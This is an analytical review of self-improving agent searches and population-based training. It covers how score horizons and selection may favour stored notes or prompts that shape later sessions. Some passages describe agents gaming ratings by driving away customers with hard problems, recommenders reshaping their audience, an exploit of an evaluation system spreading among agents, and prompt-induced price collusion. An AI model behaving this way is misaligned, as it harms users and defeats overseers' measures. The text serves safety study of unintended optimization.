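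In a small experiment, a search accepted changes that didn't help. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, had a program learn a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions. A search revised the part of the program that chose the questions, and accepted revisions that scored better on a sample of inputs. The task was simple enough that Lu could calculate exactly how much of the rule the program had worked out at each stage. By that measure, the revised program did no better than the version Lu had left unchanged.

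### Separating selection from foresight

A proposer has foresight to the extent that its untested changes are likely to help. The Price equation can separate the proposer's contribution from that of selection, using the agents' success rates as the trait. Suppose the agents in an archive average 40%, the parents that the search chooses average 45%, counting each parent once for every child, and the children average 48%. Selection has then contributed 5 points and the proposer's edits 3.

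Noise distorts this split. Some parents are selected because luck raised their scores, which makes their children look worse by comparison. The calculation then overstates selection's contribution and understates the proposer's. Retesting the parents on new tasks first would avoid this.

The split describes only what happened in one round. Finding out how the search would have gone with a weaker proposer or no selection requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and reruns the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's two ablations only partly answer this question. The version with a fixed editor still used scores to choose which agent to edit, so it doesn't measure how much selection contributed.

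The version without an archive comes closer, because scores no longer determined which agent became a parent. Most of the improvement during the run must therefore have come from the proposer, although picking the best agent at the end is still a form of selection. The full system did better, but the ablation removed both selection by score and the option of returning to older versions, so either could explain the difference.

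A cleaner test of whether choosing parents by score helps would keep the archive and choose parents at random. The side experiment with Hyperagents included this comparison, but the handwritten rule's advantage over random choice wasn't statistically significant. There is therefore only weak evidence that choosing parents by score helps beyond the benefit of having an archive.

Chen's control matched GEPA's average score without using any failed runs, but it removed only part of the information that guides the proposals. A language model still wrote the prompts, drawing on what it had learned in training about sensible instructions. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce a usable prompt, let alone working agent code. In searches over code, much of the optimization must therefore come from the model's training.

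Lu also tested whether building on earlier revisions helps. It helped a little in this experiment, but a simple fixed rule did better than searching. After Lu changed which inputs were common, the unrevised program had on average settled the answers to 9% of inputs before it finished learning. A search that started again from scratch raised this to 45%, and one that continued from its earlier revisions reached 50%. The rule, which picked whichever question helped most on the current sample, reached 53% and examined about one sixty-fifth as many sample inputs.

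One can find out where a trait comes from by comparing how often it appears in the proposer's drafts and in the versions that the search copies. If half of the retailer's draft notes steer customers toward easy requests, and 60% of the copied notes do, selection is favoring the trait, provided the samples are large enough to rule out chance. If every draft steers customers this way, the trait comes from the proposer. Changing the scorer can't remove it until the proposer writes some notes without it, because selection needs variation.

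## How far ahead the score looks

An edit to an agent's notes can lower its results today and raise them next week, so whether a search keeps the edit depends on when the scoring stops. The horizon of the score is the number of later sessions or descendants that count toward a variant's score. It usually takes one of three forms:

- One task: the score covers a single attempt, or an average over unrelated attempts, and nothing that happens afterwards.
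- A sequence of sessions: the agent keeps its memory from one session to the next, and the score combines the results of several.
- Descendants: a variant's score includes the results of later variants that the search makes from it.

### Two notes over four sessions

Suppose the retailer counts solved problems instead of stars. Without any new note, its agent solves the customer's problem in half of all sessions. The retailer tries two notes over four sessions, with these success rates:

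| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Note A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| Note B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.25 |

A search that scores one session keeps A and ranks B below having no note at all. A search that scores all four keeps B. Over n sessions, B's lead over A is

0.10(n − 1) − 0.15,

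which becomes positive at the third session.

Discounting later sessions has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. If each session counts γ times as much as the one before, B wins over four sessions only if γ is above about 0.7. At 0.6, B never overtakes A, however many sessions the score includes, because its discounted later gains add up to less than the 0.15 it loses at the start.

Testing over a longer horizon also requires more sessions. The two notes differ by 0.15 both in the first session and in total, but the total includes the noise of four sessions. If sessions are independent, the retailer needs about 87 sessions with each note for the first-session difference to reach two standard errors. It needs about 350 four-session sequences with each note, or 16 times as many sessions, for the difference in totals to do so.

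### Same total, different causes

We can't tell from the total of 2.25 why B works. Perhaps B has the agent spend part of the first session recording how the customer's account is set up, which makes later problems easier to solve.

Or perhaps B has the agent make customers fill in a long form before it helps them. Suppose half of the customers have easy problems, of which the agent solves 60%, and half have difficult ones, of which it solves 40%. The form lowers the success rate from 50% to 45% in the first session, and the customers with difficult problems don't come back. From then on the agent sees only easy problems and solves 60% of them, although it has learned nothing.

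Both versions of B produce the same four numbers, so a search that uses only those numbers can't rank the first higher. The retailer could tell them apart by giving the agent the original mix of customers again. The version that records account details would still score 0.60, while the one with the form would have lost its advantage.

### Scoring an agent that keeps its memory

An agent can carry memory from task to task even when each score covers only one task. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCon, a small program that controls how a frozen model uses its memory. It can retrieve records, insert a plan from an earlier success, merge or delete records, or do nothing. When a task ends, MemCon uses that task's reward to update its estimate of how well each choice it made during the task works. Merging or deleting records may help later tasks,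 but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these choices get no credit for that help.

The method can still work well, even though a short horizon leaves some useful choices without credit. In one set of tests with GPT-4.1-mini, a memory system's average score on six benchmarks rose from 39.0% to 42.6% when MemCon was added.

Later benefits are harder to credit because they take time to appear. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) points out that a decision to store something earns a reward only when a later task needs it. SkillOS, which learns what to store, has to group related tasks to get any such reward. Just-in-Time Memory avoids the delay by preparing stored experience when the agent needs it, so the reward comes from the same task.

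Other work does make later sessions count. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026), an agent with a frozen model attempts the same task K times and updates its memory after each attempt. If Sₖ is the score on attempt k, the objective is the expected average of the last W scores:

J = E[(S_{K−W+1} + … + S_K)/W].

Earlier attempts don't count directly toward the score, so the agent can use them to explore. If only the last three of the retailer's four sessions counted, B would score 0.60 and A 0.50, and B's weak first session would not lower its score.

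*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) applies a similar idea to a search over code. Its system, ALMA, varies the program that controls what an agent stores and how the agent retrieves it. To score a design, ALMA has the agent collect experience on one set of tasks, then measures the agent's success on another. Xiong and colleagues contrast this with earlier searches over agents, which measured only how well an agent did without past experience.

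ALMA found memory designs that outperformed the best handmade ones on all four of its game-like benchmarks. During the search, however, the memory stayed fixed while the agent did the scored tasks, which made the scores less noisy. A design therefore got credit for what the agent had stored in the earlier collection phase, but not for anything it might have learned during the scored tasks.

A short test can also miss differences between methods. *MemGuard* (2026) compared memory methods over a series of benchmark tasks without resetting the agent's memory between them. The methods performed about the same early on, when there was little to reuse, and differed more clearly later. A search that stopped after the first fifth of the tasks could easily have picked a worse method.

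### Why an agent's own score is a poor guide

When an agent rewrites its own code, its descendants' later results matter too. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an agent's own score to predict those results.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well different ratings of an agent predict its descendants' results. They took the trees of agents from finished searches and calculated how strongly the rating each search used to choose parents correlated with the highest success rate among each agent's descendants. They tested the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), which always edits the best agent so far.

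| Rating | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Relatives' scores (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose ratings rest on more test results. For the bottom row, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from each rating, so that the same results weren't used on both sides of the comparison.

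An agent's own score predicts its descendants' results only weakly. The advantage of using relatives' scores is less certain than the weighted figures suggest, because on SWE-bench it is small without the weighting. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also creates more children from agents it rates highly, which gives those agents more chances of one very good result. This could raise the correlation even if the rating were a poor measure of an agent's ability to improve.

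### Choosing parents by their clade

The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected success rate of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. In simplified notation,

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where a′ ranges over the agent a and all the descendants it will have by then, and U is an agent's success rate.

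*Huxley-Gödel Machine* proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a search could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it had exact values of clade metaproductivity (CMP), which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. The assumptions include that only the final agent's performance matters, that each rewrite uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that finding proofs uses none of it. A real search doesn't know the exact CMP values because most of the descendants don't exist yet.

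The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

For example, suppose agent P has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children have solved 6 and 7 of 20. Agent Q has solved 8 of 20, and its two children have solved 12 and 13. P's clade has 25 successes in 60 attempts, or 42%, and Q's has 33, or 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor P, which has the higher score of its own and the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor Q because its clade has the higher success rate.

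The estimate is an average, but the definition involves a maximum. To bring the two closer, the system tests successful agents more often, which gives them more weight in their clade's average.

The search doesn't always pick the clade with the highest average, because a low average may be bad luck. Instead it uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose among options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

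Beta(τ(1 + successes), τ(1 + failures)),

using the clade's totals, and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centered near the clade's success rate and becomes narrower as results accumulate. With τ = 1, P's draw would beat Q's about 7% of the time. The value of τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so it reaches 2 halfway through, when P would win only about 2% of the time. Early in the search, an untested agent's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives new agents a good chance.

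The system also separates creating agents from testing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time, choosing the agent by Thompson sampling on that agent's own results, so it soon stops testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. That allows roughly 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. At the end, the search returns the agent with the best results of its own, so descendants' results influence which agents it edits but not which one it returns.

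### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and 800 tests. GPT-5 edited the agents for SWE-bench and GPT-5 mini ran them, while two Qwen3-Coder models did the same for Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
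| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored highest on both benchmarks and took much less time, but its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench was only two tasks out of 60. The systems also differ in how they divide their tests and run them in parallel, so the experiment doesn't show how much the clade rule contributed.

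A longer run of 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified raised another starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

Transfer was weaker in a later test. Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the score rose from 50.8% to 77.9%. On two other coding benchmarks, the resulting agent's score fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on one and rose from 41.7% to 43.3% on the other. Their own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, chooses parents by the same clade rule but bases its edits on comparisons between runs. Its agent improved by 10.0 and 13.3 points on those benchmarks. Choosing good parents is evidently not enough for transfer if the edits fit one benchmark too closely.

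*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) criticizes the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on different random tasks, since an agent that gets easy ones looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues noticed that many new agents succeeded on their first ten tasks and then did worse, because easy tasks finish sooner when tests run in parallel.

Fu and colleagues test every agent on the same tasks and add a model that compares agents by reading their code. Their system, SIFT, reached 31.1% on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours. It scored slightly higher than the Huxley-Gödel Machine and used about two-thirds of the CPU time.

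In one SIFT search on command-line tasks, an agent's score didn't predict how well the same agent did in later tests. The agent with the highest score had solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged 28.1% in three full tests, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent that the judging model ranked first had solved 18 of 50 and averaged 36.7%.

### Scoring growth instead of success

A clade's success rate partly reflects how good its first agent was. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a strong agent tends to have strong children even if it is no better at making improvements. When Zhang and colleagues chose which agents from Hyperagents to try in a new domain, they used a measure that subtracts the agent's own score. For agent i, it is

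G(i) = average over descendants j of (aⱼ − aᵢ) × 0.6ᵈ,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two agents' scores and d is the number of generations between them. Suppose an agent scores 0.40, its two children score 0.50 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.60. Then

G = (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36)/3 = 0.054.

The discount reflects the idea that an ancestor deserves less credit for an improvement that appears many generations later. To reduce noise, Zhang and colleagues considered only agents with at least three descendants.

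This measure has the opposite bias, because a weak agent has more room to improve. An agent that scores zero because of a formatting mistake can get a high G as soon as a child fixes the mistake.

A more direct test is to give two improvers the same starting program and see which produces the better result. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of evidence for self-improvement, calls this a same-start comparison. It cites STOP, a system that rewrites its own improver. The rewritten improver was better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

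### The real unit of optimization

A designer may score a shorter period than the one over which selection acts. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively penalizes a model for failing to optimize. It can't be longer than the training run, because consequences after the run can't affect any update.

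For example, suppose an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designer treats each day as an episode. An agent trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes well-rewarded actions more probable, learns to take the point, so the incentivized episode is also one day. But an agent trained with Q-learning sometimes learns to give the points away about 90% of the time, even though Q-learning also ignores future rewards. Q-learning tracks the average reward for each action, and an agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with 10 points from the day before, which raises the average for giving. Carlsmith concludes that designers have to examine the training process, and preferably run experiments, to find the length of the incentivized episode.

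His definition refers to gradients, but it can be adapted to an outer search, where the incentivized episode extends to the last consequence that can affect which text the search keeps or copies. For the retailer, the intuitive episode is one conversation. But if returning customers go back to the same version of the notes, the incentivized episode can last the whole month over which the software averages ratings. It can last longer if the agent uses next month's copy of the notes with customers whom this month's notes have influenced.

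In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the intuitive episode is one agent's benchmark test. But code that leads to better edits can spread, like the notes file in Hyperagents, when the descendants that inherit it score well. The incentivized episode can therefore cover many generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine strengthens this pressure by also crediting an ancestor for its descendants' scores.

Carlsmith notes that outer loops of selection, such as training many agents and keeping the best, may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. When the model is frozen, however, there is no gradient descent to compete with selection among variants.

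A scorer can also reward predicted consequences before they happen. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. He doesn't count predicted consequences as part of the incentivized episode, but he warns that such rewards could produce a model that optimizes for the long term. Similarly, a judge that correctly predicted note B's benefits could keep the note after one session.

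### Comparing the systems

A long horizon gives an agent credit for later results, but the agent can improve those results by changing its tasks only if its outputs affect which tasks come next. Most benchmark searches rule this out by drawing tasks from a fixed set and resetting the environment after each one. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test happens or what came before. Under these conditions, the agent could still learn from note B if its memory persisted, but the note couldn't drive away customers with difficult problems.

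| System | What it stores | Horizon of the score | Can outputs change later tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts and mutation-prompts | One batch of 100 questions | No |
| GEPA | Prompts | One pass through the selection questions | No |
| Meta Agent Search | Agent code | One set of validation questions | No |
| MemRL | Notes with values | Each task that uses the note, scored separately | No |
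| MemCon | Past experience and values for memory operations | The current task | No |
| ALMA | Code that manages memory | A set of tasks after a collection phase | No |
| SICA | The agent's own code | The agent's own benchmark score | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The agent's own benchmark score | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Results of the agent and its descendants so far | No |
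| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that edits it, and any notes it creates | The agent's own score during the search; discounted growth of descendants when choosing agents for transfer | No |
| The retailer (invented example) | Notes files | One month of ratings | Yes, if the notes affect who comes back or what they ask |

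## Whether selection rewards influence over future sessions

The retailer's notes can affect which customers come back and what they ask, and the ratings from those later visits help decide which notes are kept. A search like this might select notes because they influence later sessions, even if nobody intended it to and the model inside the agent has no tendency of its own to influence them.

### The argument and its premises

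The argument has three premises:

1. Stored text affects what happens in later sessions.
2. Variants of the text differ in how they affect later sessions.
3. The search makes more copies of the variants whose later sessions score higher.

If all three hold, the surviving text will tend to influence later sessions in whatever way raises their scores, however the model was trained. Training that rewarded only results within a session may have given the model no reason to influence later ones, but the search can still keep text that makes the agent do so.

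The first premise is true by design. The second holds only if the proposer writes variants with different effects. The third is the most likely to fail. For example, the memory controller built by Jiang and colleagues gets no credit when merging or deleting records helps on later tasks.

The conclusion applies to both good and bad influence. An agent can raise later ratings by telling customers which details to have ready, or by driving away customers with difficult problems.

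The third premise can hold even if each of the search's decisions depends on only one session. In the comments on Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a reader named Ofer describes an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and randomizes all its weights when it fails. Each decision depends on a single episode, but a model lasts only if it keeps succeeding, so over a long run the algorithm favors models whose behavior in one episode helps them succeed in the next.

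The same thing would happen if the retailer discarded a note after its first failed session. Take the two notes compared earlier. Note A solves 60% of problems in the first session and 50% after that, while note B solves 45% at first and then 60%. Their chances of surviving four sessions are

A: 0.60 × 0.50³ = 7.5%

B: 0.45 × 0.60³ = 9.7%.

Note B is more likely to survive, although no single decision takes more than one session into account.

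In the same discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests looking for unintended optimization by asking whether having a given property makes a policy more likely to come out of the algorithm. He says the answer is clearly yes for acting in ways that raise future rewards under Ofer's algorithm, since any policy that lasts must do this. He knows of no mechanical way to answer the question for an arbitrary algorithm.

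### Copying the best learners

In the closest experiment, Krueger and colleagues studied models whose weights do change. They asked whether an outer loop could reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, and whether learners would then pursue it.

For the outer loop they used population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps of ordinary training, it does three things:

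1. It measures how well each learner performs.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights.
3. It randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, but not the weights.

The second step resembles a search over notes, because it copies whole learners according to their scores and uses no gradient.

### A game against one's past self

In the main test, each learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

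| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now pays 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating now raises the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. If a learner cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

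p/2 − 1/2,

which rises with p even though each act of cooperation costs 1/2 at the time.

Each learner had a single adjustable number, its probability of defecting. A policy-gradient method trained this number with a discount of zero, so only the present reward counted. This should hide the incentive to cooperate, and without PBT the learners did almost always learn to defect.

With PBT, they often learned to cooperate, and did so more often with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it before ordinary training pushes it back toward defecting.

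PBT compared learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval, not by their total reward. On that step, a learner that had cooperated throughout earned 0 and one that had defected throughout earned −1/2, so the reward already reflected the learner's earlier actions.

A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all of the other's random variation at the next step. Doing so raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 at the current step and lowered it by the other number's variance at the next. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training, but they often did under PBT with large populations.

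### Cooperation when the score covers one step

PBT also produced cooperation when it evaluated and copied learners after every step. A longer evaluation period can't explain this result, so Krueger and colleagues propose a second mechanism, based on correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. Cooperative learners therefore tend to score higher, even though cooperating lowers the reward on the step being scored.

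They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another agent. On the next step, the new copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it is now playing against its own earlier defection. If no other agent switches, both defectors earn −1/2 on the following step. The cooperators still earn 0, so PBT replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators over the next few steps.

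Two further experiments separated the mechanisms. In the first, a policy-gradient method replaced PBT as the outer loop and maximized total reward over the last T steps. Learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1, so scoring over a longer period can be enough by itself to produce cooperation.

The second experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning, again with a discount of zero. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, as in Carlsmith's example, where an agent gives its points to the next day's agent. When a cooperating agent starts to defect, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 for each further defection. Its estimate of the reward for defecting soon falls, and it goes back to cooperating. Some runs were still doing this after 50,000 steps. However, these runs began from a special starting point, which included an artificial memory of having defected and lost 1/2.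 Without that starting point, every agent learned to defect.

So if the retailer's returning customers go back to the same version of the notes, rating each conversation separately doesn't remove the incentive to influence later ones.

### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a user will click and puts its top choice first. Seeing that article makes that type of user more interested in similar ones. Users also visit more often when the top article interests them more. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing what users are interested in and which users visit.

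The simulated audience changes under any recommender, so the researchers tested whether it changed more with PBT. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, replaced less accurate ones with copies of more accurate ones every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and who used the service and what they liked also changed faster. Users' interests changed more overall as well.

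More accurate recommenders might have a greater effect on their audience, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with PBT had changed the audience more than the others when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive that PBT revealed. The overall pattern held only in simulations where user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

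### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves the learners through several copies of the environment so that each takes over a situation another has just left. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but a different learner receives the benefit.

The effect on selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the learners cooperate, and each learner is equally likely to follow any of the others. The average rewards are then

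cooperate: q − 1

defect: q − 1/2.

With swapping, a learner does better by 1/2 if it defects, whatever the others do. Without swapping, a learner that always cooperates does better by 1/2, so swapping reverses the ranking that PBT uses.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without PBT. With it, no Q-learning run settled on cooperation. The main exception was with 10 learners and copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

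The method didn't help with the news recommender. Audiences changed about as fast and as much as before, and recommenders trained without PBT learned less well. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment drift apart. Once each copy has a different audience, a recommender that does well in one may do badly in the next.

For the retailer, context swapping would mean randomly assigning returning customers to versions. It should work less well if each version has built up a different clientele.

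### From trained weights to stored text

Krueger and colleagues' outer loop copied trained weights, and their learners were far simpler than a language model. Two differences matter for a search over text with a frozen model. First, ordinary training in their experiments kept pushing learners back toward defecting. A frozen model gets no such training, so even weak selection might be enough. Second, their learners started with random tendencies to cooperate, which gave PBT something to select. A search over text can't keep a note that influences later sessions until one has been written.

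*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a system can adapt without weight updates, because shared memory or a revised prompt can carry an exploit from one use to the next.

No published experiment appears to have tested the argument directly on prompts or notes with a frozen model. Such a test would need a score that depends on what earlier sessions did and a search that copies text according to that score. It would also need a control that runs the same search but doesn't count later results toward the score of the text that caused them. Researchers could then measure whether text that influences later sessions becomes more common than it does in the control.

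The best evidence that selection alone can change a frozen model's behavior through its prompts comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Each population had 20 agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to solve arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market they lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in another they paid 1 unit for each token they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

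Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the rules of the market, and the agents had no memory or feedback. The researchers also ran a neutral version in which the program chose both the agents to remove and the parents at random. These are the averages from ten runs of each:

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
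| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because prompts that save tokens, such as "You are a silent calculator", also stop the model from working through the problem. The market didn't reward wrong answers themselves. As in the first market, accuracy rose in the neutral version, although the neutral version's rise wasn't significant, so rewriting may favor more careful prompts even without selection. Final accuracy in both markets still differed significantly from the neutral version's.

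Pilgrim and colleagues didn't measure influence over later sessions, and couldn't have, because an agent's answer in one round didn't affect the problem it faced in the next. Their results support the part of the argument about copying, including the idea that selection can change behavior that nobody set out to reward or penalize.

### Text selected in repeated games

In some older experiments, selected text could score higher because of its effect on later rounds. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) gave each of 30 agents a one-sentence personality description, such as "Open to team efforts". A frozen Llama 2 model turned each description into a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, based on the last two rounds. Descriptions with higher average payoffs were copied more often, and the model occasionally reworded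 a copy to be slightly more cooperative or selfish.

In a single round of this game, defecting always scores higher. A cooperative description can outscore a selfish one against the same opponents only if cooperating now makes them more cooperative later. In one run, the rate of cooperation stayed near 20% for about 300 generations, later rose above 70%, fell to about 10% and then rose again. Across the experiment, players whose descriptions contained "thrill-seeker" had the highest average payoff, and they often exploited cooperative opponents. Players whose descriptions contained "propensity" also did well, and they mostly achieved mutual cooperation.

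This fits the idea that selection keeps whatever kind of influence leads to higher scores. But Suzuki and Arita don't describe a comparison without selection, so random changes in a small population could explain some of the swings. The effects on later rounds also occurred within one game between two agents, not across separate sessions linked by stored text.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which generosity can benefit the giver through reputation. An agent could give up some of its resources so that another received twice that amount, and it could see how the recipient had treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with much higher scores than groups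 based on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

All three models had the same incentive, but they didn't respond to it equally. The experiment also can't separate the effects of selection from those of planning, because the agents knew that their goal was to finish with as much as possible and that the best half would survive. Pilgrim and colleagues add that the results might partly reflect a bias in how the models write new strategies.

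### Prompts that use patterns across episodes

Two studies from 2026 show that revising prompts after many episodes can pick up patterns that aren't visible in any single episode. In Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each choose from a set of options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and it has to pay to do so. However, the unsafe option always has the highest visible value. The agents aren't told this, but a proposer could work it out from the scores of many episodes.

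GEPA raised the success rate of the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents paying for the information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant kept the evolved prompt but removed the link between value and danger, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. The prompt had carried information from earlier episodes into later ones, but this is learning from the past rather than influence over future episodes, because the agents' actions didn't affect which games came next.

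Influence over time matters more in Tian's *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), where two agents repeatedly set prices in the same market and each agent's price can affect what the other charges later. After each set of market runs, a model read the records and revised a prompt that both agents shared. The revised prompts led to steadier prices and brought each agent's profit closer to what it would earn under a monopoly, although total profit didn't change significantly.

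The improvement carried over to new markets, and the prompts included advice on keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor. But the model that revised the prompt could read the full history and reason about it. Tian didn't select among competing prompts by score, so the result is stronger evidence about that model's foresight than about selection.

### Are there enough rounds of selection?

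One objection is that a search over long-term effects would be too slow to achieve much. A comment on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes this point about memories. If a system selects memories by how much they help on six-month projects, it won't get through many rounds of mutation and selection.

Suppose 1% of the retailer's notes contain a line that improves later visits, and notes with the line leave 1.5 times as many copies as the others. The ratio of notes with the line to notes without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by half each round, so most notes contain the line after 12 rounds. That takes a year if each round lasts a month, but six years if each lasts six months. Testing more notes in parallel reduces the noise but doesn't shorten the rounds.

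*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same weakness in general terms. Outer processes like bankruptcy and reproduction learn slowly and need many examples. But they respond to real outcomes, so they can correct a faster inner process that has gone wrong.

Still, selection doesn't always need many rounds. In the market that fined wrong answers, Pilgrim and colleagues' program replaced an average of only about 19 agents per run, which was enough to raise accuracy well above the neutral level. The effect was easy to detect because a good prompt improved the score right away. An effect that appears months later, mixed with many other influences on customers, would be much harder to select for. A proposer could also write the useful line often from the start, which would make selection less important.

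Successful text can also spread quickly without an outer search. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and every successful submission went into a library that all of them could read. One agent found an exploit in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through the library and later through messages. Agents chose to adopt it, so this wasn't the kind of selection the argument describes.

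### Do resets remove the incentive?

In the benchmark searches compared earlier, the incentive largely disappears when the benchmark resets after each task. An agent that keeps its memory can still affect later sessions through its notes, but its designers usually want it to.

The objection doesn't apply to a search that runs on live users, because customers remember what happened to them and can decide not to return. Resetting the agent's notes between conversations wouldn't change this. The retailer would have to break the link between a version and the customers it has influenced, as context swapping does.

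Continuous selection also makes the outcome harder to predict. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that if selection continues throughout deployment, a prediction must specify what point in deployment it describes. The retailer's notes might first improve by helping customers prepare, and only later by discouraging difficult customers.

### Selected effects and goals

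Even if a search selects text for its influence on later sessions, the model may not have that influence as a goal. In Krueger and colleagues' game, for example, each learner's policy was a single probability, so the learners couldn't represent a future reward or plan for one. Selection still made them behave as if later rewards mattered.

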